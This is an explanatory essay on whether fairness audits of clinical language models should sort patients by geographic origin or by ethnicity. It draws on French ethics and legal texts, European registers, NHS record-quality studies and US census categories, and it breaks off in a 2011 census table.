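# Geographic Group or Ethnic Group in Fairness Audits of Language Models: What Each Label Can Support

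## Geographic group, ethnic group and race: what the words mean

A fairness audit of a language model tests whether the model's outputs or errors differ between groups of people. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes a reply to a prompt. In health care, the prompt may be a patient's notes, and the reply may be a summary, a suggested diagnosis or a level of urgency. Auditors must first decide how to sort patients into groups. The attribute they use, such as birthplace or ethnicity, is the axis of the audit. Two audits of the same model on different axes can reach different conclusions even if neither contains a mistake.

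Auditors rely mostly on two measurements. The first, the performance gap, is the difference between two groups in how often the model is wrong. In an invented example, a model reads emergency-department notes and picks out the patients who need a hospital bed. Among patients who did need one, it misses 12 in 100 of those born abroad and 8 in 100 of those born in the country, so the gap is four percentage points. To compute it, the auditor needs real cases, the right answer for each, and a record of each patient's group.

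The other measurement, the counterfactual test, needs no patient records. The auditor writes a prompt, changes one detail and compares the model's answers. Suppose one version of a note describes a white man with chest pain, and the other describes an Arab man with the same symptom. If the model recommends an urgent heart tracing in only one version, the changed word may be the reason, but the difference may also be chance, because language models often give different answers to the same prompt. The auditor therefore also reruns the unchanged prompt, and the share of answers that change is the noise floor. If 9 answers in 100 change when the label is changed and the noise floor is 8 in 100, the label has had almost no effect.

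Neither measurement defines what a group's name means. "Algerian" can describe someone who was born in Algeria, holds an Algerian passport, has parents from Algeria, thinks of herself as Algerian, or is assumed by a nurse to be Algerian.

### Origin, ethnicity and race

*Tenir compte des origines des patients dans les données de santé* ("Taking patients' origins into account in health data"), Opinion 151 of France's national ethics committee (CCNE), carefully attempts to separate these meanings. The committee, which adopted the opinion in April 2026, treats geographic origin as a matter of fact: the country where a person or their ancestors were born, the nationalities they hold or once held, and their path of migration. A geographic group is a set of people who share one such fact.

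Ethnic origin is a cultural and social belonging based on a common heritage of language, religion, history or customs, and on a feeling of shared identity, which can't be checked against records. The Government Statistical Service's *Ethnicity harmonised standard* (2011), which guides surveys and other official data collection in the UK, states that there is no consensus on what an ethnic group is and leaves each person to define their own membership.

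The Government Statistical Service's *Review of ethnicity harmonised standard* (2023) examines what people have in mind when they use that freedom. People described their ethnicity through family, birthplace, heritage, culture, national identity, religion, skin colour and language, and they disagreed most about whether to include religion and skin colour. They did not regard citizenship as a defining part of ethnicity. Many people do consider birthplace part of their ethnicity, which helps explain why researchers use it as a proxy when ethnicity was not recorded.

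The CCNE holds that race has no biological basis in humans. It uses the word for a social process in which other people assign someone to a category based on physical or cultural markers they perceive, and may then treat that person worse. The committee acknowledges the paradox that race in this sense does not exist yet has effects, and takes it as its starting point. Some French researchers prefer the term "ethno-racial" because the culture people claim and the category others put them in are hard to separate in practice.

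Genetic ancestry, the descent that geneticists infer from a person's DNA, is a separate concept. Any two people differ at roughly 0.1% of the genome, and most of that variation is between individuals rather than between groups. Some variants are more common in some regions. For example, nearly 20% of people in parts of central Africa carry the sickle-cell mutation. But a patient's birthplace or ethnic label cannot establish whether that patient carries such a variant.

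Tuberculosis, hepatitis and HIV are more common in Africa than in France, so the committee regards arrival from an African country as a reason to screen for them, while skin colour adds no medical information of its own. For a study of prejudice among staff, skin colour is more useful than country of arrival, because prejudice depends on whom the staff believe they are treating.

### Facts about place

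"Origin" is also imprecise as a geographic term. The CCNE counts several facts as objective data: a person's current nationality and nationality at birth, the birthplaces of the person, their parents and their grandparents, and details of migration such as the date of arrival. It lists current residence separately, with social information such as education and occupation.

Birthplace, nationality, date of arrival and residence each pick out different people. Birthplace is fixed for life, but nationality can change, so a count of foreign nationals loses immigrants as they naturalise. Germany added "migration background" to its census partly to keep counting them. Date of arrival distinguishes between people born in the same place. HIV and tuberculosis affect African immigrants in France especially in their first years there, when housing and residence papers are least secure, so two patients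 from the same city can face different risks if one arrived last winter and the other thirty years ago. The committee attributes part of the excess Covid-19 mortality among African immigrants to their concentration in poor districts with few doctors, such as those in Seine-Saint-Denis, outside Paris, but the shortage of doctors also affects their neighbours who were born in France.

Parents' birthplace can be used to identify the children of immigrants, and Sweden has an official category based on it. Statistics Sweden assigns a "foreign background" to anyone born abroad and to anyone born in Sweden whose parents were both born abroad. Everyone else has a "Swedish background". That includes most of the Sámi, the indigenous people of the far north, who are an ethnic group by any definition but cannot be identified by any question about place. Swedish registers do not record ethnicity, so researchers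 who wanted to study Sámi health had to build a sample from the Sámi electoral roll, the register of reindeer marks and labour statistics on reindeer-herding businesses.

### Who decides a person's ethnicity

There are three ways to record a person's ethnicity. People may report their own ethnicity, as in the censuses of the United States, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. Someone else may assign it, such as an interviewer judging by appearance or a researcher judging by the sound of a name. This is called perceived ethnicity, and it may differ from what the person would have reported. Or people may report how others see them.

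The CCNE considers this last kind of record especially useful for research on discrimination, which depends less on where someone comes from than on how others perceive them. Its usefulness is limited, though, because a person may believe that others see her as North African and still not attribute a bad experience to that. The kinds of record are also easy to confuse, as the committee's own example shows. It cites EU-MIDIS, a 2008 European Union survey of 23,500 people about discrimination, as a study of how people think others see them, but respondents in France entered the sample by identifying themselves as North African or sub-Saharan.

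Statistical offices prefer people to report their own ethnic group or race. The Government Statistical Service wants interviewers not to use their own judgement. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the standards for all federal data on race and ethnicity, and its latest revision (OMB, 2024) tells agencies to ask people directly wherever possible. When that isn't possible, agencies may use an answer from someone who knows the person, a match with an existing record, or an observer's best judgement. Statistical surveys must record which method they used. Without this information, an auditor who finds "Black" in a patient's record cannot tell whether the patient or a receptionist chose the word.

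In clinical research, the kind of label used for a group often does not match the suspected cause of a difference in care. The CCNE cites evidence that African immigrant women in France who have high blood pressure in pregnancy receive slightly different care, which can delay the diagnosis of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication. The category is geographic, but the proposed explanation is unconscious bias among carers, which depends on how they perceive the patient. The same mismatch can arise with a language model. A model that receives only a written note cannot see the patient, so ethnicity can affect its output only through words in the note, such as a stated origin, a first name or a request for an Arabic interpreter.

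### Two patients

Two invented patients illustrate the difference. One is a woman born in Lyon to parents who were both born in Algeria. The other is a man born in Algiers, where his French parents, both born in France, were working. They took him home to France when he was four. Both patients hold French nationality and live in Lyon. The answers and perceptions in the table are also assumptions, because nobody could deduce them from the facts about place.

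| Basis of classification | Woman born in Lyon | Man born in Algiers |
|---|---|---|
| Own birthplace | France | Algeria |
| Parents' birthplace | Algeria | France |
| Nationality | French | French |
| Migration history | None | Moved to France at four |
| Present residence | Lyon | Lyon |
| Swedish rule, applied to France | Foreign background | Foreign background |
| Own answer on ethnicity | North African | French |
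| Perception by hospital staff | North African | White French |
| How the patient thinks others see them | North African | White French |

An audit by birthplace puts the man in the Algerian group and the woman in the French one. An audit by perceived ethnicity does the reverse. Grouping by nationality or residence does not separate them, and neither does the Swedish rule, which classes both as people of foreign background. The woman's own answer is the least certain entry. She might say "French", or "French and Algerian", or give one answer to a census and another to a doctor. The Government Statistical Service found that people adjust their answers to the setting and to what they think the organisation is looking for.

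### What official categories mix together

Official lists of ethnic groups also use geography, so an auditor cannot cleanly contrast them with a purely geographic variable such as birthplace. The definitions of OMB's seven minimum categories draw on different kinds of fact. The White category covers people with origins in the "original peoples of Europe", which is ancestry by place. The Black category covers people with origins in the "Black racial groups of Africa", which adds colour to place. Hispanic or Latino covers several national origins and "Spanish culture or origin". The standards describe all seven as sociopolitical constructs with no biological or genetic meaning, and forbid forms to indicate that some are races and others ethnicities.

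The previous version, from 1997, separated race from ethnicity, with five race categories and a separate question on Hispanic ethnicity. Many people could not use this distinction. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino either gave no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone.

The 2024 revision also created a Middle Eastern or North African category, whose members had previously been counted as White. Geography alone does not determine who belongs in it. Some members of the public wanted it to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese, but in a large 2015 Census Bureau trial that offered such a box, only 12.6% of Armenian respondents, 8% of Sudanese and no Somalis chose it. Most of the Somalis and Sudanese chose Black. The group's size also depends on the definition. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian,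 2026) gives Pew Research Center estimates for 2024 of 3.1 million people by ancestry alone and 5.2 million when birthplace, language, race and family relationships also count.

The revision would change the Lyon-born woman's category if she emigrated to the United States. The 1997 standard would class both her and the man from Algiers as White, while the 2024 standard would put them in different categories. The main surveys still use the 1997 standard. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reported that the Census Bureau announced in May that the 2027 American Community Survey would keep the 1997 categories. The administration has since proposed dropping race from the census altogether, according to *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (Wang, 2026). These categories also matter outside the United States because,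 as the CCNE points out, many medical AI tools come from there and their developers trained them on ethno-racial data. A French hospital that buys one may be using a tool trained on data that classes North African patients as White.

UK lists also include nationality. In England the Government Statistical Service recommends eighteen boxes under five headings. White and Black are colours, Caribbean and African refer to places, and Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi, Chinese and British appear to be nationalities. Gypsy or Irish Traveller describes a people with its own history and way of life. Discrimination law combines categories too. The Equality Act 2010, as quoted in Data in government's *Asking people about their ethnicity* (2021), defines race to include colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins, although the public doesn't treat citizenship as part of ethnicity. The only box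 for "British" on its own is under White, and some people the Government Statistical Service consulted thought this favoured White British respondents. The woman from Lyon would have to choose between "Arab" and a write-in line, and "Arab" would be wrong if her family is Berber.

### What an audit may claim

Auditors can draw three different claims from their results. The first is that the model performs worse for a group, for instance that it misses more of the seriously ill patients among those born in Algeria. This claim is about outcomes, so a performance gap is evidence for it whatever the cause.

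Auditors may say that the model reacts to a label, meaning that the word "Algerian" changes its answer when everything else in the prompt stays the same. A counterfactual test can show this, but not that real patients fare worse, since their notes may never contain the word.

Or they may say that the model discriminates on ethnic grounds. In the ordinary sense, a gap or a changed answer is not enough to establish this. Some patients must be worse off because of their actual or perceived ethnicity, and not because of their language, their postcode or the year they arrived. The woman from Lyon could suffer such discrimination even in a hospital whose figures show no gap between patients born in France and patients born in Algeria. If there were a gap by birthplace, the man from Algiers could be in the group with worse results although nothing in his notes marks him as anything but French.

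## Why health records describe patients by geographic origin

An auditor can group patients only by what someone has recorded about them. In most of continental Europe, that information is geographic, usually the country of birth, and France's national health database lacks even that. Much of the reason is how governments built their registers and what doctors need to know. French law also restricts ethnic data, though it allows more than people tend to think.

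### What French law allows

Article 1 of the French Constitution guarantees equality before the law "without distinction of origin, race or religion". In 2007 Parliament passed an immigration bill with a clause that would have let public institutions process data on people's racial or ethnic origins in studies of diversity, discrimination and integration. The Constitutional Council, which decides whether new laws comply with the Constitution, struck the clause down that November. It objected partly on procedural grounds, because the clause came from an amendment unrelated to the rest of the bill. It also held that such studies may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race.

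Many people took this for a general ban. *Race Judicata* (2009), an article in the *European Constitutional Law Review*, has "ban" in its subtitle. In a paper for the seventieth anniversary of Insee, the French statistics office, Jugnot describes the decision as forbidding subjective categories in research on integration and discrimination.

The Council's official commentary on its decision, quoted at length in CCNE Opinion 151, is more permissive. It gives a person's name, geographic origin and nationality before becoming French as examples of objective data, and adds that researchers may also process subjective data, such as a person's feeling of belonging to a group. On this reading, the Constitution prohibits only an ethno-racial classification defined in advance. A French researcher could therefore ask patients which group they feel part of, but the state could not draw up its own version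 of the eighteen ethnic categories recommended in England.

The boundary is not sharp. In 2016 the Defender of Rights, the public body that handles discrimination complaints, ran a survey that asked people how they thought others saw them and how they saw themselves. The answers included White, Black, Arab, Asian, mixed and Maghrebi (North African). *Le rôle de l'origine migratoire comme déterminant social de la santé* (2026), a guide to recording migratory origin published by Santé publique France, the national public health agency, reproduces the question and notes that a national survey on sexuality took the same approach in 2023. These are also lists of groups written in advance, but they seem to be acceptable because each served a single survey and let respondents reject all the categories.

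Even the CCNE's summary of the decision is stricter than the commentary it quotes. The committee writes that studies must use objective data and avoid ethnic criteria, before quoting the passage that allows subjective data. A cautious researcher could read the opinion and still conclude that only birthplace and nationality are safe to use.

The other main legal text is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 9 prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, and French data protection law repeats the prohibition. But the same article covers health data, so a hospital needs an exception for every patient record it keeps, whether or not the record mentions ethnicity.

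Under exceptions in Article 9, an organisation may process sensitive data with the person's explicit consent, or to protect someone's vital interests when that person cannot consent. It may also do so for diagnosis and care, for public health (including the quality and safety of care), and for scientific research or statistics. Most of these exceptions have conditions, such as safeguards and proportionality. A fairness audit in a hospital would probably rely on the exception for research or quality of care.

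An audit also usually reuses notes that clinicians wrote for another purpose. The CCNE explains that the new purpose must be compatible with the one patients were originally told about. Otherwise, researchers must inform patients again and, where necessary, obtain their explicit consent. In Constances, a large French health study that keeps its participants informed through letters and webinars, about 70% agree to the reuse of their genetic data. Even at this good rate, an audit would lose almost a third of its patients, and its results could be misleading if one group refused more often than another.

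In France, the data protection regulator, the CNIL, authorises the use of ethno-racial data in health research case by case. Applicants must show that the study needs the data, collect no more than it needs, and take responsibility for how they handle the data. CNIL officials told the CCNE that refusals mostly concern incomplete or poorly justified applications. Laboratories often argue that a foreign authority, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), expects ethnically representative participants, but this is not enough by itself, and the CNIL checks whether the French study has its own scientific need for the data. A hospital that wanted to record ethnicity because it had bought an American AI tool would presumably face the same check.

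### How researchers censor themselves

The CCNE reports that health researchers in France often collect less data than the law allows, largely because they read the GDPR too strictly and don't know about the exemption for research. Some don't even know that they may record country of birth, which is legally straightforward. Local data protection officers now make many of the decisions, and some apply the rules more strictly than others. The committee also heard that regulators seem warier of ethno-racial data than of data on sexual orientation, although Article 9 of the GDPR covers both.

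The opinion contains no estimate of how common self-censorship is, but there is better evidence for the resulting gaps. When Santé publique France reviewed its own studies, it found that some did not record migratory origin. Others recorded nationality in too little detail to identify immigrants, and few recorded length of residence or residence status.

Some French studies record birthplace only as a continent, a compromise the CCNE attributes to self-censorship. A single category for Africa can hide large differences between immigrants from sub-Saharan Africa and those from North Africa, because an auditor would see only the average of the two groups. Santé publique France cites figures for people aged 40 to 69 in the two French regions worst hit by the first wave of Covid-19. Excess mortality was eight to nine times as high among immigrants from sub-Saharan Africa as among people born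 in France, and three to four times as high among immigrants from North Africa.

Broad categories are sometimes reasonable because there may be too few patients from each country to analyse separately. Two studies based on EpiCov, a large French survey about Covid-19, grouped the answers to the same questions differently. The study of vaccination separated immigrants from inside and outside the European Union, on the assumption that those from inside were socially closer to the majority. The study of infection separated Europeans from Africans, because immigrants from France's former African colonies more often lived in densely populated areas and did jobs that exposed them to the virus. Both teams could choose their own groupings because the survey had collected detailed answers, whereas researchers cannot regroup patients by country if the original form offered only continents.

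### What the registers contain

Elsewhere in continental Europe, researchers often get birthplace from a population register rather than the hospital. Norway gives every resident an identity number, so researchers can link a diagnosis in one database to a birthplace in another. *Ethnicity as a risk factor for gambling disorder* (Aarestad, Erevik and colleagues, 2023) compared 5,131 people diagnosed with gambling disorder with about 30,000 other patients and about 30,000 members of the general population. The study linked diagnoses from the national patient registry to birthplace and citizenship from the social insurance database, which covers the whole population.

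The study's title refers to ethnicity, but the researchers used country of birth as a proxy, so a woman born in Oslo to Pakistani parents would count as Norwegian. The results also depended on which other variables they adjusted for. In the comparison with other patients, people born in Asia had about 30% lower odds of the diagnosis than people born in Norway after adjustment for age and sex. When the researchers also adjusted for citizenship and years of residence, the odds were about 18% higher. They suggest that less integrated immigrants are less likely to seek treatment. The second result required data on citizenship and years of residence, which a register that held only birthplace would lack.

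The Netherlands has a similar system. According to the CCNE, researchers can link health databases to the population register by social security number, or by a combination of birth date, postcode and sex, to add country of origin, income and employment. But van Rosse, de Bruijne and colleagues explain in *Design of a prospective cohort study to assess ethnic inequalities* (2012) that hospitals did not routinely record where patients or their parents were born. The team wanted to compare how often hospital care harmed 1,000 Dutch patients and 1,000 patients of "non-Western" origin, so they had to find the patients on the wards.

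A researcher first guessed each patient's background from surname, appearance and a senior nurse's opinion, and then asked those who agreed to take part where they and their parents were born. The researchers asked patients of Surinamese origin which subgroup they belonged to, because Suriname has large populations of both African and South Asian descent and birthplace does not show which group a patient belongs to. They also noted skin colour, because it might affect how staff treated the patient. The official classification used only birthplace, but the researchers also needed self-reported and perceived ethnicity.

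The Dutch rule gives more weight to the parents' birthplace than the Swedish one does. A person born abroad to two Dutch-born parents is classed as Dutch, and a person born in the Netherlands to two Turkish-born parents is classed as Turkish. Applied to France, the rule would separate the two invented patients from Lyon, whom the Swedish rule puts together. The man born in Algiers would be classed as French and the woman born in Lyon as Algerian. The rule also involves judgement. Official statistics would have classed patients born in Suriname to Indonesian-born parents as Western, but van Rosse and colleagues made an exception to include them in the non-Western group.

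German researchers avoid the word *Rasse* because of its use in Nazi law. Epidemiologists there use the census category "migration background", along with terms such as "migrant", "refugee" and "ethnicity". The CCNE notes that they sometimes use these terms interchangeably although they mean different things. Race can still enter German health care through imported software, because some American medical algorithms use it in their calculations. In May 2025, Belgium's bioethics committee took a position between the French and American ones. It accepts data on ethnic origin in clinical trials if the protocol justifies them and participants describe themselves, but rejects data on "race" even when people report it voluntarily.

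The United Kingdom and the United States routinely record ethnicity. According to Santé publique France, the British and Irish censuses are the only ones in Europe that ask people to choose from an ethno-racial list. The National Health Service in England uses categories aligned with the census and has a plan to reduce missing or wrong entries, partly by training staff to ask the question clearly and respectfully. In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 required common standards for demographic data in health care. FDA guidance from January 2024 recommends that clinical trial participants report their own race and ethnicity. If a participant cannot, it recommends that researchers ask a relative or another informed person rather than assign the categories themselves.

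France has no population register like those in the Nordic countries. Its national health data system, the SNDS, is one of the country's main resources for public health research, but it does not include country of birth, although no law forbids this. The CCNE explains the omission by the principle of minimisation, under which a database should hold only what its purpose requires. Yet the French census has recorded birthplace and nationality for more than a century, and for over twenty years doctors have entered similar details, usually country of birth, on the forms they use to report cases of HIV and tuberculosis.

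Since 2025 the census has also asked where people's parents were born. The question is optional, and in the wording that Santé publique France reproduces, the only places offered are "in France" and "abroad". An answer would show that the woman from Lyon has parents born abroad, but not that they were born in Algeria. Linking the census to health outcomes is also difficult. Researchers need the CNIL's authorisation to use a permanent sample that connects census, birth and death records. A newer match between birth and death records covers only 2022 to 2024, and most deaths of people who have emigrated from France are missing.

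### What birthplace tells a doctor

One reason doctors ask where a patient comes from is that birthplace is a clue to exposure to infections such as tuberculosis and HIV. Birthplace was first included on the French notification forms for this reason, and out of fear that immigrants would import these diseases.

The Parcours survey of sub-Saharan African migrants in France found that nearly half of those with HIV had acquired it after they arrived. Santé publique France links these infections to the insecurity of the first years in France. Birthplace therefore stands for both exposure in the country of origin and poor living conditions in France. A doctor may offer the same test for either risk, but a health ministry would need different policies for each. The date of arrival helps to distinguish the two, although some people move back and forth several times. France's public health council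 suggests recording the year of first arrival, the total time spent in France, or both.

This complicates a fairness audit, because treating patients differently by birthplace is sometimes medically justified. If a model recommends a tuberculosis test for a patient who has just arrived from a country where the disease is common, but not for one born in France, its recommendation is consistent with the CCNE's advice, whereas recommending the test because the note describes the patient as Black would contradict that advice.

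Sickle-cell disease shows why a patient's geographic origin can be informative even when the cause of a disease is genetic. A person who inherits one copy of the sickle-cell mutation is usually healthy and has some protection against malaria, while a person with two copies has the disease. Where malaria was common, carriers were more likely to survive and have children, so the mutation remained common. Migration then carried it elsewhere. The disease is more frequent among people with origins in Africa, the West Indies and parts of the Indian subcontinent.

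Skin colour is an imperfect guide to whether a patient carries the sickle-cell mutation, because it depends on many other genetic variants with a different geographic distribution. A dark-skinned patient whose ancestors lived where malaria was rare is not especially likely to carry the mutation, while a light-skinned patient with one grandparent from an affected region may well carry it. The patient's own birthplace is also an imperfect guide, since a woman born in Paris to parents from the West Indies is more likely to carry the mutation than her birthplace suggests.

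Sometimes even a country is far too large a unit. In western France, a form of aortic stenosis (a narrowing of one of the heart's valves) is unusually common in a few *départements*. The affected people descend from a very small number of ancestors who lived within 30 kilometres of each other, according to work that the CCNE cites. A national database would record all the patients born there as "born in France", and American forms would class most of them as White.

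When possible, testing the gene or enzyme itself is better than relying on a group label, because the test gives a result for the individual. For example, some people break down isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, quickly and others slowly, depending on their genetic variants. The proportions of fast and slow metabolisers differ between ethno-racial groups, but every group contains both, so a doctor cannot tell from the label which kind a patient is. The same applies to CYP2C19, an enzyme that processes some antidepressants and some drugs that reduce stomach acid.

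Labels can still help decide whom to test. The CCNE accepts ethnic categories as practical markers for a few mutations, such as the sickle-cell mutation and the BRCA mutations, which raise the risk of breast cancer and are more common among Ashkenazi Jews. It rejects these categories as explanations for complex diseases such as diabetes, asthma and most cancers. Even the accepted uses can disadvantage patients. The company Myriad Genetics patented mutations specific to Ashkenazi women, which made the test much more expensive for them than a similar one already available in Europe.

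### Whether birthplace is enough

The CCNE concludes that France should make better use of geographic data rather than adopt American-style categories. It recommends explaining to researchers and clinicians what the law already allows, giving researchers easier access to objective data on origin and migration, adding country of birth to the SNDS, and training health workers to recognise both exposure to disease and their own biases. The committee considers the change to the SNDS technically feasible and lawful, and expects it to help researchers study causes of death and identify groups at risk. AP-HP's *CCNE* (2026), a legal notice from the Paris public hospitals, summarised the recommendations in June and mentioned no government response. There appears to have been no public action on them by early December 2026.

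Birthplace is a modest addition to a health record, and a crude one on its own. France officially defines an immigrant as someone born abroad without French nationality. A man born in Algiers to French parents is therefore not an immigrant, but a database that records only country of birth could not distinguish him from an immigrant born there. Santé publique France considers birthplace alone a poor guide to migration history and recommends also recording nationality at birth.

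A more basic problem is that discrimination depends on how people are perceived, as the sociologist Solène Brun and the socio-demographer Patrick Simon stressed to the CCNE. A national survey from 2019–2020 supports this. Children of immigrants reported discrimination more often than immigrants did among people of African and Asian origin (34% against 26%), but less often among people of European origin (13% against 19%). Both groups of children were born in France, so a database that recorded only their own birthplace would put them in the same group.

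The figures are not decisive, because they are self-reported and people who grew up in France may be quicker to recognise unequal treatment as discrimination. Geographic data can still be useful, since the survey revealed the pattern by recording parents' origins. But a question about parents will miss the grandchildren of immigrants, who may face the same prejudice, and the CCNE itself expects region of birth to become less useful as generations pass.

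The committee accepts much of the sociologists' case. It agrees that research on discrimination may need data on skin colour or perceived group, and thinks researchers should collect them in dedicated studies that the CNIL authorises. It objects to recording such categories routinely, because researchers may treat a social difference as a biological one, politicians may exploit the results, and patients may be reduced to a label. The committee cites the high rates of obesity and diabetes among Latino communities in southern California, which social disadvantage largely explains.

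These risks are serious, but they are not unique to ethnic categories. Critics of the Dutch system argue that routine use of country-of-origin groups makes people forget that those groups are political creations too. The committee's solution is also less convenient for auditors than for survey researchers, who can ask people how others see them without looking at their medical notes. Auditors of a language model need to link each person's answer to the notes the model reads. A hospital could make that link for a sample of consenting patients, much as van Rosse and colleagues did on Dutch wards, but adding birthplace to a national database would not achieve this.

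In the United States, where researchers have abundant ethnic data, they have been advised to choose more carefully how they classify people. *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023), a report from the National Academies, the country's leading scientific advisory body, recommends choosing a population descriptor that fits the type of study and the question. It distinguishes a descriptor, which is a way of classifying people, such as country of birth, from a group label, which is the name of one group, such as "Algerian". Charmaine Royal, who served on the report's committee, told Medical Xpress (2023) that race should never stand in for genetic variation but could be helpful in research on the effects of racism.

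The 2023 report covered only genetics, and its terms of reference excluded clinical care. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) extended the work to biomedical research in general, which had mostly relied on the OMB categories. Lowry (2024), in *New Report Calls for Changes to How Biomedical Research Uses Race*, summarised its main advice: researchers should ask at every stage of a study whether race or ethnicity is appropriate, and explain their reasoning when they publish.

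This advice applies equally to French researchers, who have used birthplace because it was in the data, just as Americans have often used race. A hospital that suspects a model of missing tuberculosis in new arrivals should look for birthplace and date of arrival, even in the United States. If it suspects that the model serves patients worse when their notes suggest they are Arab, it needs data on perceived ethnicity, even in France, where it would have to ask the CNIL first.

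## How well recorded labels match people's own answers

In England, most patients' records contain an ethnic group, but the patient may not have chosen it. In *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources*, Razieh, Powell and colleagues (2025) linked National Health Service (NHS) records to the 2021 census for most people in England to find out how often the recorded group matches the person's own answer. Census answers are mostly people's own, although parents usually answer for young children.

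### NHS records and the census

The team found NHS numbers for 51.3 million people in the census, about 91% of England's population. They looked up these people's ethnic group in four sources: GP records (43.5 million people linked), hospital records (47.8 million), a file that NHS England builds by combining those two (47.4 million), and records from Talking Therapies, an NHS programme for anxiety and depression (6.3 million). Many patients had conflicting entries within one source, so the team tried both the most recent entry and the most common one. The most common entry matched the census slightly more often.

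Overall agreement with census answers ranged from 86% in hospital records to 92% in Talking Therapies. These averages mainly describe the White British majority. Among people recorded as "White British", at least 96% gave the same answer in the census, in every source. The figure was at least 93% for Bangladeshi, 87% for Pakistani, 83% for Indian and 80% for Chinese, and between 70% and 86% for Black African and Black Caribbean. It was at most 19% for "Other Black" and at most 6% for "Gypsy or Irish Traveller".

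Each percentage is the share of people with a given recorded label who gave the same answer in the census. The 6% for "Gypsy or Irish Traveller" means that 94% of people recorded that way gave a different answer, not that the NHS failed to identify 94% of Travellers. Small groups tend to score low on this measure because even a low error rate in a large group can put many wrong entries under a small group's label. Three-quarters of people in England are White British, and about one in 1,000 is a Gypsy or Irish Traveller. If staff wrongly entered one White British patient in 1,000 as a Traveller, there would be three wrong entries for every four real Travellers.

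Many of the mistakes are between similar categories, such as Black African and Other Black. When Razieh and colleagues merged the eighteen categories into five, agreement was at least 88% for White, Asian and Black people in every source. Merging helped less with the Mixed and Other categories, because people recorded under them had often chosen a different broad group in the census. An auditor can therefore compare Black and White patients with some confidence, but should be wary of any result for "Other".

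Hospital records were the weakest source. About a fifth of patients had no usable ethnicity recorded, only "not stated" or "not known". The hospital categories also date from the 2001 census, which had no box for Arabs or Travellers. If the invented woman from Lyon moved to London and ticked "Arab" in the census, a hospital could not record that answer in its national return. NHS England's combined file fills gaps in GP records with hospital entries, so it covers more people, but it matches the census no better than GP records alone, and sometimes less well.

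The study also left out recent migrants and people who had not taken part in the census. Agreement could be lower among all emergency department patients.

The Office for National Statistics (2023), which runs the census in England and Wales, found much the same pattern in an earlier comparison using the 2011 Census. Agreement was above 96% for White British and below 16% for Other Black. The census answers were up to ten years old by then, so some of the disagreement could have come from people changing how they describe themselves. Using the newer census removed most of that delay, but agreement for Other Black hardly improved.

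In May 2024 the Office for National Statistics broke the 2021 results down by age, region, country of birth, deprivation and other characteristics. Mostly the same groups had the highest and lowest agreement in each breakdown. In GP records, average agreement across five levels of neighbourhood deprivation was 96.7% for White British people and 4.6% for Gypsies and Irish Travellers, so differences in deprivation do not explain the gap.

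### How a wrong label gets into a record

In *Qualitative interviews to understand methods and systems used to collect ethnicity information*, Quayle, Jones and colleagues (2023) consulted 22 people who work with three of these NHS sources. Participants described hospital staff who find it awkward to ask about ethnicity and enter "not stated" instead. One participant suspected that GP staff are less likely to ask patients who look White British. Some GP practices and hospitals collect more detailed categories than those on the national list, then lose the detail when they convert their data to it.

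When a patient's answer does not fit the list, staff at a GP practice may ask where the patient was born and work out an ethnic group from that. Some entries in the ethnicity field are therefore guesses from birthplace, though nobody knows how many. The interviewees managed or processed data rather than registering patients. Those who worked with Talking Therapies generally understood that patients should identify their own ethnicity, which may be one reason why its records match the census best.

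NHS records do not show who supplied an entry, so Razieh and colleagues could not separate the guesses from the patients' own answers.

### Conflicting entries in the United States

In the United States, disagreement is concentrated in different groups. *Discrepancies in Race and Ethnicity Documentation* (Magaña López, Bevans and colleagues, 2016) compared what 280 patients at the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health had told researchers with what admission clerks had entered in their records. The two sources agreed well on who was Hispanic (114 people by their own account, 109 in the records) but disagreed on those patients' race. Fifty-five of the Hispanic patients called themselves White, but the records listed only seven as White and put nearly all the rest under "other" or "unknown". The two sources did not differ significantly for patients who were not Hispanic.

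The clerks asked about Hispanic ethnicity and race separately, the format that federal standards then preferred, and many Hispanic people find the race question hard to answer. An auditor who used these records to select White patients would have left out most of the Hispanic patients who consider themselves White. The sample was small and unusual, with more than half the patients born abroad, but larger studies have found similar results. Magaña López and colleagues cite a comparison of birth and death records for American infants, in which the entries conflicted for 1.2% of White infants, 4.3% of Black infants and 30.3% of Hispanic infants. In the earlier studies they reviewed, agreement between patients and records ranged from 39% to 97%.

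### Indigenous births in Western Australia

Errors in a label cause more trouble when the people a record misses differ from the people it finds. Lawrence, Christensen and colleagues (2012) measured this difference in Western Australia in *Adjusting for under-identification of Aboriginal and/or Torres Strait Islander births*. They used a survey whose interviewers had gone door to door between 2000 and 2002 to find families with Indigenous children. A parent or carer had identified each child as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. The researchers linked 3,820 of the children to the midwives' records of their births.

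The midwives' form records only the mother's Indigenous status, and official statistics usually derive the baby's status from hers. This method would have identified 77% of the Indigenous children. Most of the others had a mother who was not Indigenous, so presumably the father was. In the remaining cases, the mother identified as Indigenous in the survey but the midwife had not recorded her as Indigenous. Mistakes in the other direction were rare, at under half a percent.

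The method found almost 99% of the children in the most isolated areas but only 63% in the least isolated. The children it missed were better off on average. They had been absent from school for about 23 days in the previous year, compared with 43 for the children it found. About 10% had been born underweight, compared with 13%, although this difference could be due to chance. Official figures therefore made Indigenous babies look less healthy than they were.

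Lawrence and colleagues corrected for this by estimating, for every birth on the register, the probability that a survey would have identified the baby as Indigenous, and adding up the probabilities. The correction raised the number of Indigenous births by about 25% and lowered the share of those babies who were underweight. The researchers warn that the method works only for totals and should not be used to analyse individuals, because it does not show which babies the records had missed. Auditors who have to assign each patient to a group could not correct their data this way.

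### Birthplace as a stand-in for ethnicity

Birthplace can be tested in a similar way, since people report both their birthplace and their ethnicity in a census. In the 2011 Census of England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics counted 48.6 million residents born in the UK and 7.5 million born abroad. Its *Ethnic group, England and Wales* gives the number of White British residents that year as 45.1 million, 2.1% of whom were born abroad. The rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

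| 2011 Census, millions | Born in the UK | Born abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White British | 44.2 | 0.9 | 45.1 |
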